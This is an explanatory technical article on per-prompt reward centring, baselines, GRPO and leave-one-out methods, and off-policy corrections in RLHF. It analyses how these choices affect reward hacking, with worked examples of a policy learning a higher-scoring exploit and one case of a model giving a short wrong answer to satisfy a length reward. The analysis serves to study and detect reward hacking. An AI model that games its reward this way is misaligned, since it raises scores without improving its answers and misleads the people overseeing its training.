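# Per-prompt reward normalisation and baseline choice in RLHF, and their effect on reward hacking

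## What is being normalised, and why do prompts need it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A second model learns to predict those judgements as a numerical score, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. Before using a score, the algorithm usually subtracts an estimate of the typical score for answers to the same prompt, and it may also rescale the result. Practitioners call these adjustments reward normalisation. They affect how steadily training runs, and they may also affect reward hacking, in which scores rise but the answers do not improve.

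### The three steps of RLHF

The RLHF recipe took its familiar form in two OpenAI papers, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models. Both start from a language model already trained on human-written examples.

People first compare answers to the same prompt. In the summarisation project, labelers chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, and OpenAI released 64,832 of these comparisons. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs for each prompt. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the labels are noisy.

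The reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns one number, $r(x,y)$. Developers build it by replacing the word-predicting layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number, then training the model to give the preferred answer the higher score.

In the reinforcement-learning step the language model goes by the name of policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, because it assigns a probability to every possible answer. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the policy's parameters towards higher scores. The full reward that Stiennon and colleagues used was

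$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. Averaged over the policy's answers, the log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they began. The last term is therefore a KL penalty, and $\beta$ sets its price. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to the sort that the reward model saw in its own training. The second purpose matters because $r$ only stands in for human judgement: the RLHF Book, an online textbook, describes the reward signal as "at best a proxy objective".

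### Why a prompt's scores can sit at any level

Most reward models learn through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It turns a difference in scores into a probability that a person prefers one answer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training minimises the average of $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $y_w$ is the answer that the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the one that the labeler rejected. Both answers in a pair belong to the same prompt. Now add to every score a number $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone:

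$$\big[r(x,y_w) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_l) + c(x)\big] = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l).$$

The added number $c(x)$ cancels, so the loss is the same whatever its value, and no number of comparisons can determine it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the zero level of a reward model "arbitrary for each prompt". The prompt offset is the part of the reward that all answers to a prompt share.

Suppose two answers to a tax question score 5.0 and 4.0, and two poems written for another prompt score −2.0 and −3.0. Both gaps are 1.0, so the reward model predicts the same 73% preference for the higher-scoring response in each pair. Its training does not justify concluding that the worse tax answer is better than the better poem. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) also conclude, in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, that rewards under different prompts are not guaranteed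 to share a scale.

The offset makes no difference to the ideal result of the reinforcement-learning step either. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey, write out the policy that maximises the KL-penalised reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities for each prompt sum to one. Adding $c(x)$ to the reward multiplies the numerator and $Z(x)$ by the same factor, $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, and leaves $\pi^*$ as it was.

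Still, the level that the loss leaves open for each prompt may carry information, since one network scores all the prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this in *Poolwise* on 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated four answers per prompt for helpfulness from 0 to 4. With each of six reward models, they picked the best 30% of all the answers, once by raw score and once after subtracting the mean score of twelve separately generated answers to the same prompt. The subtraction doesn't change the ranking within a prompt, but it lowered the average rating of the chosen answers for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The answers chosen by raw score averaged 3.20 to 3.33, against 2.83 for a random pick, so for the worst-hit model the subtraction undid more than half of the benefit of using a reward model.

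That result is a good reason to keep the offset when filtering a dataset, where the task is to choose between prompts. It is much less relevant to reinforcement learning, because a policy cannot raise its score by choosing easier prompts during training. It can only change its answers, so only reward differences between answers to the same prompt matter.

### Baseline, advantage and group

If the offset affects neither the reward model's loss nor the ideal policy, it may seem odd that anyone removes it. The reason lies in how training estimates its next move. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters $\theta$ so as to raise the expected reward $J$. Leaving the KL penalty aside, it is

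$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x) \,\big].$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)$ points towards parameters that make the answer $y$ more probable, so training pushes the probability of each sampled answer up or down in proportion to its reward. In the example above, both tax answers are pushed up, the worse one almost as hard as the better, and both poems are pushed down. The part of the push that answers to the same prompt share cancels on average over very many samples, because the probabilities of all answers to a prompt must sum to one. But a real training step uses only a few answers per prompt, so the shared part can outweigh the one-point difference that distinguishes the better answer from the worse.

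The remedy is a baseline, a number $b(x)$ that the algorithm subtracts from the reward before the update. So long as $b(x)$ does not depend on the particular answer, the expected gradient stays the same and only its noise changes. What remains after the subtraction, and after any rescaling, is the advantage, the number that actually multiplies an answer's update. In the simplest case

$$A(x,y) = r(x,y) - b(x).$$

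A natural choice for $b(x)$ is the expected reward of the policy's own answers to $x$. Subtracting this expectation without rescaling is called per-prompt centring. The exact expectation is unknown, so an algorithm has to estimate it. PPO trains an extra network, the value function, to do this. Another method, which uses fewer resources, samples several answers $y_1, \dots, y_G$ to the same prompt in the same training step, called a group, and uses their mean reward $\bar r$. The advantage of answer $i$ is then $r_i - \bar r$. An offset $c(x)$ raises $r_i$ and $\bar r$ equally, so it cancels. The advantages are +0.5 and −0.5 for both the tax answers and the poems.

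Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, goes further and divides by the standard deviation $s$ of the rewards in the group. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, set its advantage, $(r_i - \bar r)/s$, beside that of a variant called Dr. GRPO, which is $r_i - \bar r$ alone. Much confusion comes from treating such steps as one. Three operations need to stay apart:

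- Subtracting a baseline, $r_i - b(x)$, moves all answers to a prompt by the same amount, and the gaps between them stay as they were.
- Dividing by a spread, $(r_i - \bar r)/s$, stretches or shrinks all the gaps in a group by one factor, which differs from group to group.
- Transforming the reward non-linearly, $f(r_i)$ with $f$ an S-shaped curve for instance, changes some gaps more than others, depending on where the answers lie on the scale.

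Authors use "normalise" for more than one of these operations. In the InstructGPT paper it means subtracting a single constant, while Demir and colleagues use it for GRPO's subtraction and division together.

### The single shift of early RLHF

Early RLHF work shifted all rewards by a single constant. After training their reward model, Stiennon and colleagues shifted its outputs so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero. InstructGPT's developers did the same with their labellers' demonstrations before starting reinforcement learning, because such a shift doesn't change the reward model's loss. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) set the initial policy's average reward to zero so that they could compare reward models.

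Each of these shifts applies one number to the whole reward model, but the Bradley–Terry loss leaves a separate offset undetermined for each prompt. Suppose human-written answers average 4.5 on the tax question and −2.5 on the poem. Subtracting their overall mean of 1.0 leaves the tax answers with scores of 4.0 and 3.0 and the poems with −3.0 and −4.0. The human-written answers now average zero, but the policy update still reinforces both tax answers and penalises both poems.

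Early RLHF already compared each reward with a value specific to its prompt, estimated by a learned network. Both OpenAI projects used PPO, whose value function estimates the expected reward from the prompt and the text so far, and both initialised the value network from the reward model. GRPO later replaced this network with the group mean.

### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward, the score that training actually uses, without the intended improvement or at its expense. Researchers who work with learned reward models often call it over-optimisation. A formal version, which Li and colleagues take from Skalse and co-authors, writes $J(\pi)$ for a policy's expected proxy reward and $J^*(\pi)$ for its expected true reward. The two rewards form a hackable pair if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

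$$J(\pi) < J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi').$$

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one available policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering what people want. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) points out that avoiding this is very restrictive, since a non-trivial pair of proxy and true rewards is unhackable only if both rank policies in the same order. Almost any imperfect reward is therefore hackable, and proving that a reward is hackable is little evidence that a given training run hacked it.

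Detecting reward hacking requires two curves from the same run, one for the proxy reward and one for a measure of quality that the run did not optimise. Hacking shows when the proxy keeps rising while the independent measure stalls or falls. Stiennon and colleagues used human judgements as the independent measure. They trained a range of policies against an earlier version of their reward model, under stronger and weaker KL penalties, and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with the reference ones. The summaries improved under light optimisation but got worse as optimisation increased, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

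Human labels are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score, which rose and later declined. Aouad and colleagues use the same setup, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion.

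A widening gap between proxy and gold reward is weaker evidence of reward hacking than a stall or fall in gold reward. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy that equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the gold reward and the noise have equal variance, gold reward rises by half a point on average for each extra point of proxy reward, so the gap widens even though quality keeps improving.

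The second measure also has to be truly independent of the first. In the synthetic experiments, the gold model defines the true reward, but real projects have no such model. Wang and colleagues describe a substitute from Anthropic, where researchers split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised against one and evaluated with the other. The two scores agreed early in training and diverged at high reward. This test catches errors peculiar to one model, but it can miss a preference that labelers in both halves share, such as one for long answers, because both scores then rise together. Where an answer can be right or wrong, correctness is a more reliable measure. Li and colleagues trained a small model on the sum of two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for an answer under 200 tokens. Asked for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21, the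 model answered "1" in eight tokens, but the correct answer is 4.

KL divergence from the starting model is easier to measure than quality, but it is an unreliable sign of reward hacking when training methods differ. It is more informative within a single method. Gao and colleagues found that policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same KL. With reinforcement learning, however, the gold score both improved and deteriorated over much larger KL distances than with best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. A policy can drift in ways that affect neither the proxy nor the gold score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal while adding little KL. The acceptable distance also depends on the reward model. In the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, the KL worth allowing grows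 only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Changing the normalisation changes the optimiser, though less drastically than moving from sampling to reinforcement learning, so two runs that end at the same KL may still have exploited their reward to different degrees.

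## Does subtracting the expected reward change what the policy learns?

Subtracting the expected reward does not change what the policy learns on average, because a baseline that does not depend on the particular answer changes only the noise in the gradient. Training that would favour an exploit without the baseline therefore favours it just as strongly with it. Noise still affects how fast a finite run learns and where it ends up. The result also requires that the answers come from the policy being updated, or that exact weights correct for the difference, and much current training does not meet this condition.

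### Why a baseline cancels

Statisticians call the vector $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x)$ the score function, which has nothing to do with the scores that a reward model gives. For a fixed prompt $x$, write it as $s(y)$. Subtracting $b(x)$ from every reward takes $\mathbb{E}[b(x)\,s(y)]$ away from the expected gradient, and that quantity is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[b(x)\,s(y)\big] = b(x)\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

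The baseline is the same for every answer, so it factors out of the sum. The gradient of an answer's log-probability is the gradient of its probability divided by that probability, so the probability weights in the sum cancel. This leaves the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the same proof token by token. There the baseline may depend on the prompt and the text so far, but not on the next token, so the proof covers PPO's value function. The argument still holds when the KL penalty is added to the reward.

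The proof requires only that the baseline be independent of the answer whose reward it adjusts. The baseline can be a hundred points off, and it can come from a network, a running average or other answers to the prompt. If it depends on the answer being adjusted, it cannot be factored out of the sum and may change the expected gradient.

### The gradient as a covariance

Since the score function averages zero, the policy gradient for one prompt is a covariance:

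$$\mathbb{E}[r\,s] = \mathbb{E}[r\,s] - \mathbb{E}[r]\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \operatorname{Cov}(r, s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y) - r(y'))\,(s(y) - s(y'))\big],$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are two independent answers to the same prompt. In the last form the rewards appear only as within-prompt differences. Training therefore reinforces whatever goes together with higher reward among the policy's own answers to a prompt. An exploit does exactly that, and so does a real improvement. Nothing in the formula separates them, with or without a baseline.

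It also follows that the policy learns nothing from a group of answers with identical rewards. This happens often with pass/fail rewards. If the policy passes with probability $p$, all $G$ answers in a group get the same reward with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$, which *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls the silent-group rate. For a prompt that the policy gets right 90% of the time, about 43% of groups of eight are silent.

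### Does it matter that the group mean includes the answer's own reward?

The group mean $\bar r$ seems to break the rule, because the reward of answer $i$ is part of the mean that the algorithm subtracts from it. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, brought to RLHF, avoids this by averaging only the other answers:

$$b_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j = \frac{G\bar r - r_i}{G-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_i - b_i = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

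Subtracting the group mean $\bar r$ gives every answer $(G-1)/G$ times its leave-one-out advantage in every sample, because $r_i$ makes up $1/G$ of $\bar r$. The other rewards in $\bar r$ are independent of answer $i$, so they add nothing to the expected gradient, as in the proof. The $r_i$ term reduces the expected gradient by a fraction $1/G$ without changing its direction.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, presents leave-one-out as a repair of the group mean and tells readers to expect a modest difference. "Repair" overstates the change when groups are of equal size, because the two baselines then differ only in step size, by 12.5% for groups of eight and under 2% for groups of 64. For this reason, Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, call Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group mean without rescaling, "practically equivalent"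 to RLOO. If group sizes varied between prompts, those with small groups would get slightly less weight with the group mean.

### A worked example

Suppose a policy answers two prompts, and on each it picks either an honest answer or one that uses an exploit, with probability one half. On prompt A, the honest answer scores 8 and the exploit scores 9. On prompt B, the honest answer scores 1 and the exploit scores 2.

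Let $\theta$ be the exploit's logit, so that the policy samples the exploit with probability $\sigma(\theta)$. When this probability is one half, the score function for $\theta$ is +0.5 if the policy samples the exploit and −0.5 if it samples the honest answer. Each sampled answer therefore moves $\theta$ in proportion to $(r-b)$ times its score. The table compares a common baseline of 5, the average reward over both prompts, with a baseline for each prompt equal to its own expected reward.

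| Prompt | Baseline | Push on $\theta$ after sampling the exploit | Push on $\theta$ after sampling the honest answer | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +2.00 | −1.50 | 0.25 | 3.06 |
| A | 8.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 5 | −1.50 | +2.00 | 0.25 | 3.06 |
| B | 1.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The mean push towards the exploit is 0.25 in every row. With the common baseline, both answers to prompt A have positive advantages, so whichever answer the policy samples becomes more likely. Half of the single-answer updates therefore make the exploit less likely. With the per-prompt baseline, every update makes the exploit more likely, because a sampled honest answer gets an advantage of −0.5 and loses probability to the exploit.

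Per-prompt centring thus makes the push towards the exploit steadier without weakening it. With four sampled answers to prompt A and a baseline of 5, the combined push points away from the exploit in 5 cases out of 16. These reversals are only noise, though in a short run they could look like resistance to hacking. All the numbers would be the same if the exploit were instead a better answer, and engineers want the baseline because it steadies the push towards better answers.

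The variance is exactly zero only if the answers are equally likely and the expected reward is known perfectly. Estimating the expected reward from a real group adds noise. With two sampled answers to prompt A and the leave-one-out baseline, the averaged push is zero if the answers are the same and 0.5 if they differ. The mean is still 0.25 and the variance is 0.06, compared with 1.53 for the common baseline with two answers. Using the group mean instead multiplies the average push by $(G-1)/G$, which halves it to 0.125. If the exploit is rarer, say 10% of answers, the expected reward on prompt A is 8.1, and the pushes still both favour the exploit, at 0.81 after the exploit and 0.01 after the honest answer.

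### What less noise can change

Noise limits how large a step is safe. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, start from a standard bound on the progress of one update with step size $\alpha$ and gradient estimate $g$:

$$\mathbb{E}[J(\theta_{t+1})] - J(\theta_t) \;\ge\; \Big(\alpha - \frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\Big)\,\|\mathbb{E}[g]\|^2 - \frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\operatorname{Var}[g].$$

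Here $L$ limits how quickly the true gradient can change as the parameters move. The step size that maximises the guaranteed progress is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{L}\cdot\frac{\|\mathbb{E}[g]\|^2}{\|\mathbb{E}[g]\|^2 + \operatorname{Var}[g]},$$

and the guaranteed progress shrinks by the same fraction. For prompt A with a baseline of 5 the fraction is $0.0625/3.125$, or one fiftieth. With the per-prompt baseline it is one. On this bound the better baseline allows steps fifty times as large, each with fifty times the guaranteed gain in proxy reward. The bound is a worst case for updates from single answers, and averaging over a large batch narrows the gap. Still, two runs with different baselines and the same number of steps may have climbed the proxy reward by very different amounts. If the run with less noise shows more hacking, it may simply have got further along the same route. Comparing the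 runs at equal proxy reward as well as at equal step count helps to tell these cases apart.

The expected reward is a good baseline, but it is not always the least noisy one. Han and Hu restate an older result that the variance-minimising baseline is

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\|s\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|s\|^2\big]},$$

an average of the rewards that gives more weight to answers with a large score function. Long answers tend to have larger score functions, and they often earn more reward too, so Han and Hu expect the best baseline to lie above the mean in many cases. In the worked example both score functions have the same size, so $b^*$ equals the mean.

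A baseline can also change how training proceeds, even when the variance is the same. Chung and colleagues showed this by training a policy to choose between three options with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They used natural policy gradient, a variant of the policy gradient that makes much larger changes after sampling an unlikely option. They compared baselines half a point above and half a point below $b^*$, which give gradients of equal variance. With the higher baseline, all fifteen plotted runs reached the best option. With the lower one, the policy settled quickly, in some runs on the option with reward 0.7. A low baseline gives most sampled options a positive advantage, so the policy repeats whatever it tried first, which Chung and colleagues call committal behaviour. In a simpler test with two options, rewards of 1 and 0, and a fixed baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of 100 runs got stuck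 on the worse option, and larger step sizes made this more common.

Mei and colleagues (2023) show in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* that subtracting the expected reward lets natural policy gradient converge to the best option, even though the variance is unbounded with or without the baseline. They therefore attribute the benefit to less aggressive updates, which keep the policy from abandoning an option too early, rather than to reduced variance.

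For reward hacking, the "best option" is the one with the highest proxy reward, which may be the exploit. A poor baseline can leave a policy stuck on an honest answer scoring 8 when an exploit scoring 9 exists, but it can just as easily leave the policy stuck on a mediocre exploit that it sampled early, so it is not a reliable safeguard. The evidence for permanent trapping also comes from tiny problems and from natural policy gradient, and Chung and colleagues prove a convergence result in favour of the ordinary policy gradient. The baseline's effect also depends on the optimiser. *Zero Collapse* (2026) reports that a baseline made plain gradient steps much steadier on a task where reward vanishes beyond a threshold, but made much less difference when the step size adapted automatically.

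### When another policy wrote the answers

The proof assumes that the policy being trained generated the answers. In practice, a separate program built for fast text generation usually produces them. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) lists several reasons why this program's probabilities differ from the trainer's. The two programs may use different numerical precision, and the order in which numbers are added can also change the result. In one 4-bit format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 gives 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) gives 2. The generation program may also run on older parameters, because waiting for every long answer to finish would leave hardware idle. Training on answers from another policy is called off-policy training.

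The textbook correction is the importance ratio. If $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the answers, each answer gets the weight

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}.$$

An answer that the trainer produces 30% of the time and the sampler 20% of the time gets a weight of 1.5, which corrects for it being sampled too rarely. With exact ratios, $\mathbb{E}_\mu[w\,s] = \sum_y \mu\,(\pi/\mu)\,s = \mathbb{E}_\pi[s] = 0$, so subtracting a baseline still leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

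Exact ratios are hard to use on long answers because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. A steady discrepancy of 1% per token grows to a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens, so a few answers can dominate an update. Engineers therefore replace $w$ with a limited version $f(w)$. Truncation caps the ratio at a maximum, masking drops answers whose ratio falls outside a range, and clipping forces the ratio into an interval around one. Han and Hu show that once $f(w)$ differs from $w$, the weighted score function $f(w)\,s$ generally no longer averages zero, so adding a constant $c$ to all rewards changes the expected update by $c\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f(w)\,s]$.

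Suppose that on both prompts the trainer still gives the exploit a probability of 0.5, but the sampler gives it only 0.2. The exact ratios are 2.5 for the exploit and 0.625 for the honest answer, and the expected push towards the exploit is 0.25 with any baseline. Capping the ratio at 2 makes the expected push depend on the baseline. With the common baseline of 5, it becomes 0.05 on prompt A and 0.40 on prompt B, although the exploit gains one point on both. With no baseline, it is −0.20 on prompt A, so training moves away from the higher-scoring answer.

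Han and Hu propose targeting the covariance between the reward and the weighted score function, which constant shifts in the reward do not change. The leave-one-out baseline estimates this covariance without bias when the ratio covers the whole answer, and the group mean does so up to the factor $(G-1)/G$. In the example, the leave-one-out push is 0.21 on both prompts, so centring again removes the effect of the prompt offset. The push is below 0.25 because the cap reduces the weight of an answer that the sampler underproduces, and it would do the same to a good answer.

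Most algorithms apply a separate ratio to each token. These ratios behave better numerically, but they adjust only the choice of the next token, and the text before it still occurs as often as the sampler produces it. Even without clipping, then, token-level ratios give the gradient of a substitute objective that approximates the real one near the sampling policy. Clipping or truncation adds a further error, which the group mean does not remove. For answer-level ratios the average of $f(w)\,s$ is one fixed vector. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so that vector drops out. With token-level ratios there is a separate average $\bar s(h_t)$ for each prefix $h_t$, the prompt plus the text so far, and each answer passes through its own prefixes. The sum of these averages differs from answer to answer, and the expected update contains the extra term

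$$\operatorname{Cov}_\mu\Big(r,\ \sum_t \bar s(h_t)\Big).$$

The term is zero when the ratios are exact or the two policies agree, but otherwise the estimate is generally biased. The prompt offset still cancels in the group-centred advantages. This bias comes from how rewards vary with the prefixes.

The baseline also affects PPO's clipping, which depends on the sign of the advantage. PPO stops updating a token with a positive advantage once its ratio rises above the upper limit, and a token with a negative advantage once its ratio falls below the lower limit. These limits are usually 0.1 to 0.2 above and below one (*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, 2026). For example, a token in the honest answer to prompt A might have a ratio of 1.3. With a baseline of 5, its advantage is +3 and PPO doesn't update it, but with a baseline of 8.5, its advantage is −0.5 and PPO makes it less likely.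 In *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization*, Bai, Yao and Zhang (2026) deliberately shifted the baseline in training runs and found that a method using a KL penalty instead of PPO's clipping was less sensitive to the shift.

Some methods drop the ratios for whole answers, and the choice of baseline can then change what the policy learns. For a broad class of such updates, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) prove in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that training can leave the optimal policy unchanged only if it includes a KL penalty and the baseline equals the optimal expected reward minus that penalty. Shifting the baseline away from this value makes training more cautious about answers that the data cover poorly.

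Marek and Ryabinin tested this sensitivity by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, while slightly perturbing the sampler's weights. They compared different reward scales, including +1 for success and 0 for failure, and group-centred rewards. If the sampler and trainer had the same policy, these two would give the same expected gradient up to scale. With the mismatch, training was least stable with the +1/0 rewards and most stable with the group-centred rewards. They explain this by a term they call drift, which is the expected reward at a prefix multiplied by the average score function there. Drift pulls the trainer's policy towards the sampler's even when every answer earns the same reward. The sampler then receives the trainer's new weights, and the error builds up.

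Group centring shrinks drift but cannot remove it, because the expected advantage is zero for the prompt but not at each prefix. An answer that opens with an exploit has a positive expected advantage from then on, so drift also reinforces the sampler's typical wording after that opening, whether or not the wording affects the reward. This effect on hacking is inferred from the algebra, since Marek and Ryabinin measured stability and task performance, not reward hacking.

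Their correction, score centring, subtracts the average score function at each prefix. The trainer can compute this average from the next-token probabilities. In models of up to 30 billion parameters, score centring matched or beat methods based on importance ratios when the sampler ran at reduced precision. Han and Hu recommend it for clipped or truncated token-level ratios, but consider it redundant for answer-level ratios with a group mean. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) finds that it can degrade as the sampler falls further behind the trainer.

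## Which errors in the reward does centring remove, and which does it leave?

Per-prompt centring removes the part of the reward error that is the same for every answer to a prompt. It doesn't change the difference in reward between any two of those answers, so if the reward model ranks an exploit above the honest answers, the exploit still ranks above them after centring.

### Quality, offset and bias

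Write the proxy reward as

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + c(x) + w\,\phi(y).$$

Here $q$ is the true quality of the answer and $c(x)$ is the prompt offset. The number $\phi(y)$ measures some feature of the answer, such as how often it uses a certain phrase, and $w$ is the undeserved reward per unit of that feature. Subtracting the expected reward for the prompt gives

$$r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}[r \mid x] = \big(q(x,y) - \mathbb{E}[q \mid x]\big) + w\,\big(\phi(y) - \mathbb{E}[\phi \mid x]\big).$$

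Centring removes the offset, the average quality and the average bias, all of which are the same for every answer to a prompt. It leaves the gap between two answers unchanged at $\Delta q + w\,\Delta\phi$. The bias doesn't have to be linear, because any error $e(x,y) = r(x,y) - q(x,y)$ splits into its average for the prompt, which centring removes, and the remainder, which it keeps.

In the worked example of the last section, the honest answer and the exploit scored 8 and 9 on prompt A, and 1 and 2 on prompt B. Suppose that on both prompts the honest answer has a quality of 2 and the exploit a quality of 1, and that the exploit's feature earns 2 undeserved points. The offsets are then 6 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B. Centring removes both offsets, so the two prompts now give the same rewards, but the exploit still scores one point more than the honest answer when it should score one point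 less.

How much of a bias centring cancels depends on how common the feature already is. If nine answers in ten contain the phrase and $w = 2$, the bias adds 0.2 to the advantage of each answer with the phrase and subtracts 1.8 from the advantage of the one without it. Once every answer contains the phrase, the bias contributes nothing. Training then stops reinforcing the phrase but doesn't discourage it, and the centred rewards no longer show that the policy learned to use it.

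### What the ideal policy keeps

As the first section showed, an offset cancels against the normalising factor $Z(x)$ in the ideal KL-penalised policy. Comparing two answers under that policy shows what does matter:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} + \frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}.$$

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) defines two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt.

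An exploit with a one-point reward lead therefore ends up equally common on prompts A and B. If the starting model chooses it half the time and $\beta = 1$, the ideal policy chooses it 73% of the time. If the starting model chooses it only 1% of the time but $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy chooses it 99.6% of the time. A higher $\beta$ or a smaller lead would make the exploit less common, but centring changes neither.

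Rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ also shows that, at the optimum, the reward minus the KL penalty equals $\beta \log Z(x)$ for every answer. With that value as the baseline, every advantage is zero, including the exploit's. Small advantages can therefore mean that a run has finished optimising its proxy reward, but they are not evidence that the proxy is sound.

### Correlations between prompts and within prompts

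A natural check for bias is to score answers to many prompts and see whether the reward rises with some feature. The result can mislead, because the overall covariance has two parts:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(r,\phi) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid x],\, \mathbb{E}[\phi \mid x]\big)}_{\text{between prompts}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Cov}(r,\phi \mid x)\big]}_{\text{within prompts}}.$$

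This example has two prompts (a research question and some small talk), each with two equally likely answers. The feature is the number of citations in an answer. Two invented reward models each score all four answers.

| Prompt | Citations | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research question | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Research question | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Small talk | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Small talk | 2 | 2 | 7 |
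| *Overall correlation with citations* | | *+0.81* | *+0.45* |
| *Between-prompt covariance* | | *+6.0* | *0* |
| *Within-prompt covariance* | | *−0.5* | *+1.0* |

Reward model 2 would train the policy to cite more, even though its scores correlate less strongly with citations than reward model 1's. Reward model 1's high correlation comes entirely from giving answers to the research question higher scores. On either prompt, it gives the higher score to the answer with fewer citations.

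To see why only the within-prompt part trains the policy, give the policy a single parameter $\theta$ that makes the feature more common on all prompts, so that $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{\theta\phi(y)}$, where $\pi_0$ is a fixed policy. Its score function is $\phi(y) - \mathbb{E}[\phi \mid x]$, and the policy gradient is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Cov}(r,\phi \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Cov}(q,\phi \mid x)\big] + w\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}(\phi \mid x)\big].$$

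The between-prompt part doesn't appear, whether or not the algorithm subtracts a baseline. The right-hand side separates the legitimate reason for using the feature (quality) from the illegitimate one (bias). In the exploit example, quality contributes −0.25 and bias +0.50, which add up to the push of 0.25 found in the last section. A positive within-prompt covariance isn't necessarily a sign of bias, since citations may make an answer better.

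Much of the variation in real reward models' scores lies between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that the between-prompt share on HelpSteer was 45% to 65% for eighteen scorers, compared with 26% for the human ratings. On its successor, HelpSteer2, the human ratings have almost no between-prompt variation, but the share was still 34% to 64% for six reward models. A correlation computed over a whole dataset may therefore be a poor predictor of what the policy will learn.

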